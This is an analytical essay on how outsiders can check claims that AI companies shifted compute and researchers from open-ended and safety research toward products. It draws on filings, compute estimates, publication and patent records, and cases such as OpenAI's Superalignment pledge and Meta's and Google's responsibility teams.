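Fear of dismissal can silence current employees. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, for what it described as mishandling sensitive information. The three disputed this in an open letter and wrote that the company's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI said it had fired no one for raising safety concerns and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation,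 according to Zvi, a critic of the company, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Korbak had earlier written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and glad that he was allowed to say so.

Outsiders can't yet tell whose account of the dismissals is right. Even if OpenAI's account is right, employees who are unsure which conversations broke the rules will probably say less to anyone outside the company, including reporters who ask about research priorities.

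### Whether whistleblower law covers research priorities

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents as part of their job. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

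Moving researchers from open-ended work to advertising doesn't meet that standard, because a company could legally reassign every scientist in its lab. An employee would have a better case if the move broke a safety commitment. The act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If a company promised in its framework to run certain tests before each release, then moved the testers to an advertising team and skipped the tests, a covered employee could report the breach.

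Securities law offers another route, because a federal rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements had done this. The rule might help an employee who knew that a company had misled investors about its research. Suppose a registration statement said that most compute went to long-term projects, but internal logs showed that only a fifth did. The employee could take the logs to the commission because the company had misled investors, whereas the low share alone would be only a business decision.

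Both laws mainly protect reports to the authorities or, under the California act, to certain people inside the company. An employee who gives the same information to a newspaper generally takes the legal risk herself, which helps explain why reporters often rely on unnamed sources.

### Testimony under oath

A court can make people answer questions they would refuse to answer for a reporter. A confidentiality agreement with an employer doesn't normally excuse a witness from testifying, though a judge may keep trade secrets out of the public record. A witness who knowingly lies about something important to the case commits a crime. Opposing lawyers can ask how the witness knows what she claims and confront her with documents the company had to hand over.

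Testimony in Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI shows how questioning can reveal where an account came from. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and its former chief scientist, testified in October 2025 about a memo he had written for the board before it briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. He said that much of the material had come from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked all of it with the other people involved. Someone who had read only the memo might have thought it drew on several independent witnesses.

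His testimony dealt mainly with Altman's conduct and the board's decision, not with how OpenAI divided its chips. Older emails from the dispute contain more about research resources, including a 2018 email in which Musk wrote that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year to have any chance against Google. The emails help explain why OpenAI's leaders sought commercial funding, but they aren't evidence of how the company divided compute years later, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

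A lawyer could ask Mark Chen under oath what share of OpenAI's compute goes to foundational research and what he counts as foundational, and compare his answers with the company's logs. But a judge would allow this only if it was relevant to the case. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's promises to operate as a nonprofit, and a company can keep or break such promises regardless of how much it spends on research. Being under oath also doesn't help a witness know about teams she never worked with. If Langford repeated his account in court, readers could be more confident that he believed it, but he would still be guessing at his managers' motives unless the other side had to produce their messages.

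## Financial filings and estimates of computing use

The amounts in a company's financial filings deserve more trust than those in a leaked memo, because executives who publish false accounts risk lawsuits and penalties. But accountants sort spending into categories meant for investors, and none of them matches open-ended research. A filing can therefore disprove some claims about redirected compute, but it shows little about what researchers use the compute for.

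### What counts as research and development

Under US accounting rules, research is a planned search for new knowledge that may lead to a new product or a much better one. Development turns that knowledge into a design, and includes building and testing prototypes. Routine changes to existing products count as neither. Companies report research and development as a single figure, which combines the pay of scientists who study how models reason with the pay of engineers who design new ways to rank advertisements.

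In its annual reports, Meta describes research and development expense as mainly the cost of technical staff who develop new products and improve existing ones. This expense was $43.9 billion in 2024, $5.4 billion more than in 2023. The total covered FAIR, Instagram's engineers, the advertising systems and the headsets, and Meta gave no separate amount for FAIR. If the company had halved FAIR's budget that year, growth elsewhere could have hidden the cut.

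Moving people from research to advertising may not change a company's reported research and development spending. If Meta transferred 500 researchers, each costing $1 million a year, from FAIR to a team that designs new advertising models, their annual cost of $500 million would count as research and development both before and after the move.

Alphabet reported spending $49.3 billion on research and development in 2024, up from $45.4 billion in 2023. It reports the cost of developing its general AI models separately from the results of its search and cloud businesses, but under "Alphabet-level activities", a heading that also includes philanthropy, shared corporate costs and some legal fines. A larger loss under that heading could therefore reflect more spending on Gemini or a bigger fine.

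Some companies separate research from development when they answer the government survey behind the official statistics on corporate research, but the government keeps each company's answers confidential and publishes only totals. Starting with annual reports for 2027, a new accounting rule will require listed companies to show how much of each expense line went to pay and how much to depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment such as servers. Readers will be able to tell whether research and development spending grew because of staff or equipment, but not what the staff worked on or what the equipment was used for.

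### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company has promised to keep Claude free of advertising, according to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*, so any redirection of its research would be toward products that customers pay for.

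Anthropic reported its total spending on compute and the cost of serving customers, but did not publish a full breakdown of its compute. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the rest by subtraction.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent a total of $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Its "cost of revenue", which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion. Those customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the total, because cost of revenue can also include expenses such as support staff. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access to Claude cost at most $0.64 billion. Subtracting both amounts leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

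| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filed by Anthropic |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filed by Anthropic, as cost of revenue |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Estimated by Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Estimated by Tom's Hardware |
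| Paying customers' share, at most | 44% | 27% | Arithmetic from filed figures |
| Share for training, research and internal use, at least | 51% | 66% | Arithmetic from the estimates |

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* gives the same compute totals. Auditors check the annual accounts in a registration statement but usually give half-year figures a lighter review.

Serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which uses the filing in a model of how a lab should pay for safety research. That share therefore seems to have fallen steadily, from 44 percent in early 2025 to 27 percent a year later. Over that year, spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold, while the cost of serving paying customers slightly more than doubled.

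These figures rule out the claim that most of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to serving customers. They also make it unlikely that the combined share for training, research and internal use fell over the preceding year. For that share to have fallen, it would have had to exceed 66 percent in early 2025, which is possible only if nearly a third of the $1.14 billion assigned to paying and free users in that period was spent on something other than compute for them.

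Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had, so it could probably have sold them more. Gan infers that the company values an extra unit of compute more for research than for the revenue it would bring in. If so, Anthropic was keeping chips for research that it could have used to serve customers, whereas critics usually accuse AI companies of the opposite.

A company can become much more commercial while using a smaller share of its compute to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years, and the proportion of it left after the cost of serving customers rose from 12 to 85 percent. The company was earning far more from each chip that served customers, so the falling share of compute doesn't show that products had become less important.

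### What the other two-thirds paid for

Training the next version of Claude counts as research and development, even when Anthropic plans to sell the model within weeks. Models released in the six months to the end of September 2026 produced over 80 percent of the company's third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1* in the finance newsletter OnlyCFO. Anthropic could soon lose many of its customers if it stopped training new models, so much of its research spending is a regular cost of staying in business.

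The newsletter OnlyCFO showed how much this classification matters by counting half of Anthropic's research and development expense as a cost of serving customers. That would cut the share of first-half revenue left after those costs from 85 percent to about 55 percent. OnlyCFO chose one half arbitrarily, and nobody outside the company knows the right fraction.

Internal use is just as hard to classify. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The compute for that work falls into the same remainder whether Claude was writing software for an experiment or for a new billing page.

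Anthropic's business plan makes it even harder to separate capability research from commercial strategy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the filing that the core of the plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. On that reading, the research and the strategy are largely the same.

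The published figures are even compatible with a steep fall in open-ended research's share of compute spending. Such research might have received $0.6 billion in the first half of 2025, half of the $1.20 billion estimated for training, research and internal use, and the same amount a year later. Its share would then have dropped from 26 percent to 7 percent, while the wider category's share rose from 51 percent to 66 percent. Nothing suggests that this happened at Anthropic.

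Shares of spending can also differ from shares of chips, because companies pay different prices for the same computing power. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, about $5 billion of that went to short-term contracts, which the company called significantly more expensive than its multi-year agreements. It expected to use more short-term compute in the near future.

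Suppose a company rents 100 chips at $1 an hour each and uses 60 for research and 40 to serve customers. When demand rises, it rents another 20 chips for customers at $2 an hour each. Serving customers now takes half the chips but 57 percent of the spending. Research still has its 60 chips, but its share of spending has fallen from 60 percent to 43 percent.

Anthropic itself may not have a precise breakdown of its computing use. It told investors that it runs its compute as one shared pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", as Gan quotes from the filing. The cost of serving customers therefore depends partly on how accountants divide the shared computing costs.

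### Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI

OpenAI has filed for a share offering only confidentially, so its accounts are not public. The best-known estimates of how it divides its compute come from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch's estimate for 2024 started with press reports that broke down OpenAI's compute spending. OpenAI owned very few chips that year, so its bills from cloud providers covered nearly all the compute it used. According to those reports, it spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development. Gan says this was about three quarters of the total, which would then be just under $7 billion.

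Epoch AI then estimated that OpenAI had spent about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released, such as GPT-4.5. These runs produce the versions that customers use, after researchers have tried out methods on smaller runs. They accounted for a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and any other research and development.

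That remainder includes many experiments that helped OpenAI decide how to train its next commercial model, so it does not measure open-ended research. Epoch AI does not say how many of the experiments served this purpose. Even if the final training runs had cost twice as much as Epoch AI estimates, they would have accounted for only a fifth of research and development compute.

Epoch AI estimated that research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, as Gan reports. Epoch AI also cites a projection of about $9 billion for research and development compute that year, and describes OpenAI's planned compute spending of roughly $50 billion in 2026 as about three times its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of nearly $17 billion, of which $9 billion would be 54 percent. These figures are consistent with the estimate but don't independently confirm it, since they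 all come from Epoch AI and may rest on the same reports.

An error of $1 billion in each year's estimate for research, in opposite directions, would be enough to erase the whole decline in research's share. If the true amounts had been $4 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025, with the totals unchanged, the share would have been 60 percent in both years. It is more likely than not that the share fell, but audited figures could show otherwise.

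Anthropic's filing allows a partial check on the organisation's work. Gan cites the organisation's estimate that Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its 2025 compute budget on research and development. In the filing, everything other than serving paying customers, including serving free users, accounts for at least 62 percent. The two figures agree reasonably well, which gives some reason to trust the organisation's estimates for OpenAI too. This agreement is weaker evidence if the Anthropic estimate drew on numbers Anthropic had given to journalists or investors.

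OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, or 56 percent of its $34 billion in total spending, according to leaked accounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year* reports that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained the accounts and the Financial Times confirmed his numbers. If the projection of $9 billion for compute was right, compute made up nearly half of research and development spending, and most of the rest was presumably pay.

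Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* sensibly treats the leaked statement as "reported, not filed". It gives OpenAI's net loss as $60.4 billion, while The Decoder puts it at around $39 billion. The two agree on total costs, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the 56 percent figure, but a public filing would let readers check which loss is right and why the other differs.

### Testing Mark Chen's claim

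Mark Chen said in February 2026 that long-term, foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute and investment. Whether the estimates support his claim depends on how much of the company's research and development he counts as foundational.

His claim fits the 2024 estimates fairly easily. Research and development other than final training runs accounted for about 67 percent of OpenAI's compute spending. If three quarters of that went to foundational research, it would have been a majority of all compute spending. That proportion is high, given how many experiments prepare for the next commercial model, but not impossible.

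The 2025 estimates make it much harder to support Chen's claim that most compute went to foundational research. If research and development took 54 percent of compute spending, and final training runs again used a tenth of that share, the rest of research and development came to just under half of all compute spending. Even if every experiment was foundational, Chen could reach a majority only by also counting some of the training of released models.

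He may well count training a more capable general model as long-term research. Many researchers would, and OpenAI would train such models even if it had no customers. Under this broad definition, his statement about compute is probably true for 2025, though only by a few percentage points, and his statement about investment fits the leaked accounts. But the definition also makes the claim less reassuring. Training the next ChatGPT model would count as foundational research, so the claim could be true of a company that had given up every project without a commercial use.

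The estimates can't show whether his statement was true when he made it, because OpenAI was planning to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026 and could have divided the new chips very differently. The estimates also don't separate language models from other research, so they can't show whether the researchers who complained that their requests were refused were getting less compute than before.

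### Why research's share fell

On the same estimates, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose by 80 percent, from $5 billion to $9 billion. Its share of the total fell from three quarters to about half because spending on everything else, mainly serving users, grew faster, from less than $2 billion to nearly $8 billion. The falling share therefore does not confirm that OpenAI redirected compute from research to products.

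OpenAI's customers would have needed many more chips even if its executives had never decided against research. By the end of 2025 the company was taking in $2 billion a month, according to The Decoder, up from $1 billion a quarter a year earlier. Revenue thus grew about sixfold, while the compute used for everything except research and development grew less than fivefold, so growing use of ChatGPT could account for the entire fall in research's share.

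A company's spending on research compute doesn't by itself show whether research lost computing to products. Suppose OpenAI spent $9 billion on research compute in 2025. If it had planned to spend $12 billion but cut that because ChatGPT needed the chips, researchers would have lost a quarter of what management had promised them, and "redirection" would be a fair description. If it had planned to spend $9 billion all along, there would have been no redirection. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider would need the original budget and a record of later changes, and ordinary accounts include neither.

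Commercial pressure can also change research without changing its share of compute. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, probably because competition left too little time to use more. If so, competition affected how OpenAI trained the model, but the company could have used the freed chips for other research and development experiments, in which case its accounts would have looked the same.

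Work on a product can also help later research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably did not earn back the cost of developing GPT-5 in the four months before a newer model replaced it, but adds that what researchers learned from GPT-5 probably helped them with later models. If a company's accounts had to label each experiment "product" or "research", many experiments would need both labels.

### What a filing would have to disclose

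To settle a claim that a company has redirected compute, a filing would need to report chip-hours as well as dollars, because dollar figures change with the price of each contract. It would need to divide both by purpose and separate paying customers from free users. The large category that Anthropic's figures leave undivided would need separate figures for training models for sale, research with no planned product, and internal use by product teams. Experiments that serve both research and a planned product should have their own line, because otherwise the company could change the reported split by choosing where to count them.

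The company would also have to keep the same definitions from year to year, or recalculate earlier figures whenever it changed them. Otherwise it could raise its reported research share by relabeling a product team's experiments as research. If it also disclosed how many chip-hours management had set aside for research, and how many of those it later gave to customers, readers could distinguish a deliberate shift from an increase in demand.

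To let readers check a claim about moving researchers, a company would have to report how many moved between the lab and product teams during the year, in each direction. It could do this without naming anyone or describing any project.

US rules require none of this. Competitors would learn less from annual totals published some months late than from a current breakdown by project. Producing the totals would be harder for a company that doesn't record compute by purpose, and Anthropic's description of its shared pool suggests that it doesn't. But Gan reports that Anthropic labelled one week of its research compute, on a best-effort basis, to estimate how much went to safety. Such labels are too rough for audited accounts, but a company that can produce them for one week could produce them for a sample of weeks each year.

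Anthropic must now publish accounts every quarter, so outsiders can repeat the calculation from its registration statement and see whether customers' share rises. The accounts would also give them a first chance to look for the shift toward safer projects that Bernstein found after earlier companies went public. However, his evidence came from patents, and a company could make that shift without changing how much it spends on research.

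## Publication, authorship and hiring records

Anyone can look up a company's papers, patents and job advertisements without a leak or the company's help. Papers and patents also name the people who did the work, which financial filings don't. But a company chooses what to publish and patent. These records can also appear months or years after the work, so they are more useful for checking an old report than a new one.

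### Counts and subjects of papers

Researchers submit papers to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, in May and present them in December. They may have begun the work a year earlier. If a company moved half of a lab's researchers in January, the lab could keep publishing their finished work for another year, and its paper count would barely change.

Secrecy is the main reason a lab's paper count can fall without a shift away from research. A lab's share of papers can also fall because the field has grown. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A lab with 60 of those papers in 2014 and 240 in 2024 would have quadrupled its output while its share fell from 5 percent to 2 percent.

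Counts also depend heavily on method. In December 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which collects data on AI companies, credited Alphabet with 11,213 AI publications and Meta with 3,032 in its *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which used the PDFs of papers from selected conferences, lists 98 papers for Meta and 57 for Google. Google has nearly four times as many papers as Meta in the first count but little more than half as many in the second.

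Neither count can show a move from a lab to a product team. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the tracker generally adds a subsidiary's papers to its parent's total, so a paper from DeepMind and one from Google's advertising engineers would both count for Alphabet. ETO closed the tracker in May 2026. Separate counts for FAIR, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft Research in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, so a reader who wants one will probably have to compile it.

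Estimates of industry's place in AI research also vary with what researchers count. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) cites figures from the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, showing that companies produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) reports that industry researchers contribute to more than 45 percent of papers at AI conferences. But Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors* covers a much wider range of articles and finds company authors on only a small minority. Companies dominate the work that needs the most compute, so a count that includes every journal will make them look less important.

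*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers at top AI conferences fell from 11 percent in 2020 to 9 percent in 2022, but cautioned that this did not necessarily mean companies had reduced their presence in AI research.

The subjects of a lab's papers are better evidence of its goals than the number of papers, but they change even more slowly, because researchers need results on a new subject before they can publish on it. They can also mislead, mainly because labs follow research fashions. If the share of a lab's papers about language models rises from 20 to 60 percent, management may have ordered the change, or the lab may have followed the rest of the field. Comparing the lab with university departments over the same years would help to distinguish these explanations.

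When a count covers only certain conferences, a change of subject can also look like a drop in publishing. Researchers often present work on recommendation systems at KDD, SIGIR and the Web Conference. ETO includes all three in its list of top AI conferences, but *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* covers none of them. A scientist who switched from image recognition to recommendations could therefore disappear from a count based on that paper's five conferences while publishing as much as before.

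### Authors who move from universities to companies

Researchers usually name their employer on each paper, so their papers give a rough job history, though a job change doesn't show until the next paper. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, measured the flow of researchers between universities and industry. Their follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), used OpenAlex, a publication database, and found that many leading researchers had moved to industry over the previous decade, particularly to major technology companies. Young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move, and their work tended to become less novel and less influential afterward.

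Job histories drawn from papers end when a person stops publishing. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses US Census Bureau job records, which show who employs a person whether or not they publish. Among the 42,000 AI researchers the study followed, the share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27 to 32 percent over roughly the same period, so counting papers would have missed most of the move to industry.

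The economists then compared researchers who left a university for a company with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years later, those who had joined companies wrote about 65 percent fewer papers a year than the others and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. They also obtained 530 percent more patents than the others.

Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar drop using the online professional profiles of 150,000 computer scientists. Five years after researchers joined Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft, their publications had fallen by about 57 percent relative to those of researchers who took tenure-track university posts. AI papers fell by 46 percent and other computer science papers by 65 percent. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record as a result.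 This estimate may be too high, because researchers had been publishing at an increasing rate before they joined these companies, perhaps to get hired.

Their results on quality are more favourable to companies than those of Jurowetzki and colleagues. Researchers who joined the six companies published less overall but produced more AI papers in the top tenth by citations.

None of these studies tracks moves within a company. A scientist who moves from FAIR to Instagram keeps the same employer, so she would not count as having moved. The studies do show how much less people publish once they work for a company, even if they continue to do research. So if a researcher stops publishing, that is weak evidence that she has joined a product team.

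### Patents and job advertisements

Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, and databases take longer to fill. ETO warns that its latest three years of complete patent data usually cover the period from three to six years ago. These lags particularly affect data on companies that have recently begun to patent more, as a company turning toward products might.

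Patent counts mislead mainly when a company changes how readily it files. IBM's patents rose after it began to reward scientists for them, and a new legal department could have the same effect at another company. Subject categories may not help much, because ETO sorts AI patents by uses such as agriculture, entertainment and business but has no category for advertising.

The inventors' names are more useful than patent totals. If a scientist who used to publish from FAIR is named on a patent for a method of ranking advertisements, she has probably worked on advertising, even if she has published nothing since. But patents will identify only some of these people. In the study by Akcigit and colleagues, joining a company raised a researcher's chance of patenting in a given year by only 6 percentage points.

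Job advertisements are the earliest of the public records because companies post them before the work starts. They show what a company wants to do, but it may never fill the post. They can mislead mainly because they reflect outside hiring, and a company may transfer staff internally without advertising publicly.

The wording of a job advertisement can still be informative. For example, Meta's advertisement for MRS Research, its recommendations unit, promises long-term research. If a lab stopped advertising research jobs just as product teams began seeking the same specialists, that would be better evidence of redirection than a rise in product jobs alone. ETO last updated its staff counts in late 2024, so they can't be used to assess the events of 2026.

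### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* explains that the delay applied to material the company considered strategic. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely. These articles all retell the Financial Times story, so they count as one report.

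The sources said DeepMind wanted to protect its lead over competitors, which would explain secrecy without any cut in research. Some of the reported decisions had more to do with reputation. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

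One former researcher came closer to alleging that the company had redirected research, saying that it now "cares more about product and less about getting research results out", according to Xataka On. But the remark contrasts products with publishing results, so it doesn't establish whether researchers were still free to do the work.

A drop in DeepMind's papers would fit either explanation. In 2022, before the new rules, DeepMind produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to an analysis by the search start-up Zeta Alpha that Sifted reported. A lower share in 2026 would show only that DeepMind had become less visible.

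The length of a drop in publications would help show whether an embargo explains it, because an embargo only postpones papers. Suppose a lab finishes 200 papers a year at a steady pace, and in January it starts a six-month embargo on the quarter that are strategic. It will publish 175 papers that year, because 25 are delayed until the next, and then 200 a year again. If the count stays low for several years, the lab must be suppressing some papers completely or producing fewer.

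The subjects of the missing papers would also help distinguish secrecy from a turn toward products. Secrecy should mainly remove papers on language models and other work close to Gemini, while a turn toward products should remove work with no commercial use, such as studies of animal intelligence. Both kinds of paper could disappear if DeepMind moved its neuroscientists to Gemini and kept their new results secret. A reader could check the long contributor lists in Google's technical reports on Gemini for scientists who used to publish on other subjects. A listing confirms that a scientist contributed to Gemini, though perhaps only for a few weeks.

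The best evidence would be DeepMind's own record of papers submitted for approval. If researchers submitted as many as before but fewer were published, the company was restricting publication. If they submitted fewer, they may have been doing less open-ended research, or they may have stopped writing papers they expected managers to reject. Staff lists and logs of chip use from before and after the change could show which explanation is right.

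### Following a lab's authors

Although a lab's total output is ambiguous, a reader can follow the people who produced it. The procedure takes patience but no inside access:

1. Choose a year before the reported change and list everyone who gave the lab as an employer on a paper that year. Put interns and people with university posts on a separate list. As Fortune (2025) notes, OpenAI, DeepMind and FAIR have allowed established academics to keep university appointments, so a professor who drops the lab's name may only have ended a part-time arrangement.
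2. Search for each person's papers two or three years later, and record the employer and subject. Check co-authors and earlier jobs as well as names, since many researchers share a name.
3. Sort the people into those who still publish from the lab, those who publish on advertising or recommendation systems at the same company, those who do other product work there, those who have left, and those with no recent papers.
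4. Remove from the advertising and recommendation group anyone who already worked on those subjects in the first year.
5. Repeat the search for an earlier pair of years, and count moves from product teams into the lab as well. Some researchers change subject every year even when the company's priorities stay the same.

The result will show a change of subject more reliably than a change of purpose. A paper on recommendation systems may report open-ended research, and many such systems choose videos or posts rather than advertisements. Changes in listed affiliation can also mislead. A FAIR scientist who now lists Meta Superintelligence Labs may still be working on the same project, because Meta moved the whole lab into that division.

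A reader can also work backward from Meta's advertising models. This means finding papers and technical posts about GEM, the model for which Meta doubled the number of training chips in late 2025, or about the newer system that uses language models to describe advertisements, and then looking up what each author published before. An author who previously listed FAIR as their affiliation may have transferred, but may also have helped with one paper without changing jobs. A second advertising paper, or a professional profile that names the new team, would make a transfer more likely. This method can identify individual transfers but not the proportion of FAIR that moved, because it leaves out everyone who stayed.

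People who have stopped publishing have to count as unknown, because they may have joined a product team, or they may be doing secret research in the same lab, managing other researchers or taking a long leave. If a reader traces 100 authors and finds 45 still publishing from the lab, 15 publishing from other employers, 5 publishing on advertising at the same company, and 35 with no recent papers, then between 5 and 40 percent of the 100 could have moved to advertising.

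Leaving out the 35 would give a figure of 8 percent, which is probably too low. Product teams usually give people less reason to publish than labs do, so researchers who moved to advertising are more likely to be among the 35. Counting all 35 as transfers would be just as wrong, because many researchers publish less after joining any company.

Professional profiles and patents can reduce the uncertainty. If they show that 10 of the 35 are still in the lab, 8 have left the company and 7 work on advertising, the range narrows to between 12 and 22 percent. Some people will remain untraceable even with good data. Miserocchi and colleagues began with almost 900,000 author names and found a unique matching profile for fewer than a third.

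## What happens to safety research

A company that turns toward products can weaken its safety research in three ways. It can cut the research's staff or compute. It can keep both but assign the researchers to problems in products it already sells, which leaves fewer people to study the dangers of more capable models. Or it can move a safety team under a different executive, leaving the team with less information about new models or less freedom to report bad results.

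Suppose a company employs 40 researchers who study whether future models might deceive their developers. If it dismisses 20 of them, its payroll will show the loss. If it tells all 40 to work on reducing harmful advice from its current chatbot instead, it can truthfully say that it has as many safety researchers as before, and the change would show only in a list of projects. If it moves them to the legal department, the payroll and the project list can both stay the same, and outsiders would have to learn from the researchers whether they can still test models before release.

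### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. According to Gan, OpenAI pledged this work 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years.

OpenAI's pledge was smaller than a promise of a fifth of its compute each year. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. It would have had to provide 20 units for safety research by July 2027, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly. If the whole company used 200 units in the final year, those 5 units would be 2.5 percent of the total. OpenAI could also have kept the pledge by providing almost nothing at first and most of the 20 units at the end.

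Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He also wrote that safety culture and processes at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". As the team's leader, he knew what it had asked for and received, so he is a strong witness to the shortage. But he gave no figures and didn't say which other teams had received the compute.

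Later that month Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's compute had never come close to 20 percent. One of them said OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, so it could have meant 5 percent a year or a large delivery in the fourth year. Altman publicly told Leike that he was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". His reply came close to accepting the criticism, but he didn't say how much compute the team had received.

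Based on these accounts, the team very likely got far less compute in its first ten months than it expected. The accounts can't show that OpenAI broke the pledge, because more than three of the four years remained. But after Leike left, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups. It could still claim to be meeting the pledge by counting compute used for alignment work anywhere in the company, and it doesn't seem to have published a running total to check this against.

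It is also unclear whether the chips went to products. Leike's remark about shiny products was about the company's culture, and the refusals may have come from a choice between kinds of research, as in Jerry Tworek's case.

There are few figures to compare with OpenAI's pledge. Anthropic estimated, in a figure Gan cites, that safety received about 6 percent of its research compute during one week in 2026. If research took between two thirds and three quarters of all its compute, safety received roughly 4 percent of the total. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed in 2024 that companies devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. These figures are hard to compare because Anthropic's estimate covers one week of compute, the 2024 proposal concerns money, and OpenAI's pledge covered only one kind of safety research.

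### Meta's Responsible AI team

In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which had looked for problems such as bias in training data. The Information, a technology news site, cited an internal post saying that most members would join the generative AI product team and others would work on AI infrastructure. Meta confirmed the change. Its spokesman Jon Carvill said the company would keep investing in safe and responsible AI, and the team's former members would continue to support that work across Meta.

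This is one of the clearer cases of safety staff moving to a product team, since the company and the reporters agreed on where most of them went. How the move affected their work is much less clear. A specialist who sits with the engineers building a chatbot may catch a fault months before a central reviewer would. She may also spend her time on the next release and drop any study that takes a year.

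The team may not have had much influence even before Meta dissolved it in November 2023. Business Insider had reported earlier that year that layoffs had badly weakened the team, that it had little autonomy, and that it had to negotiate at length with other parts of the company before its proposals could go ahead. Records of releases that the specialists delayed or changed before and after November would show whether they gained or lost influence, but Meta has published none.

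### Google's responsibility teams

Google has moved its responsibility teams several times, for conflicting reasons. In early 2024 it split up a team of about 30 people who checked new AI projects against the company's principles and had done more than 500 reviews the previous year. BTW Media reported that the team's leader, Jen Gennai, was leaving and that nine in ten members had moved to trust and safety, the division that fights abuse of Google's services. That left about three people in the original team. There were no reports of layoffs. A Google spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said the change showed the company's commitment to responsible AI.

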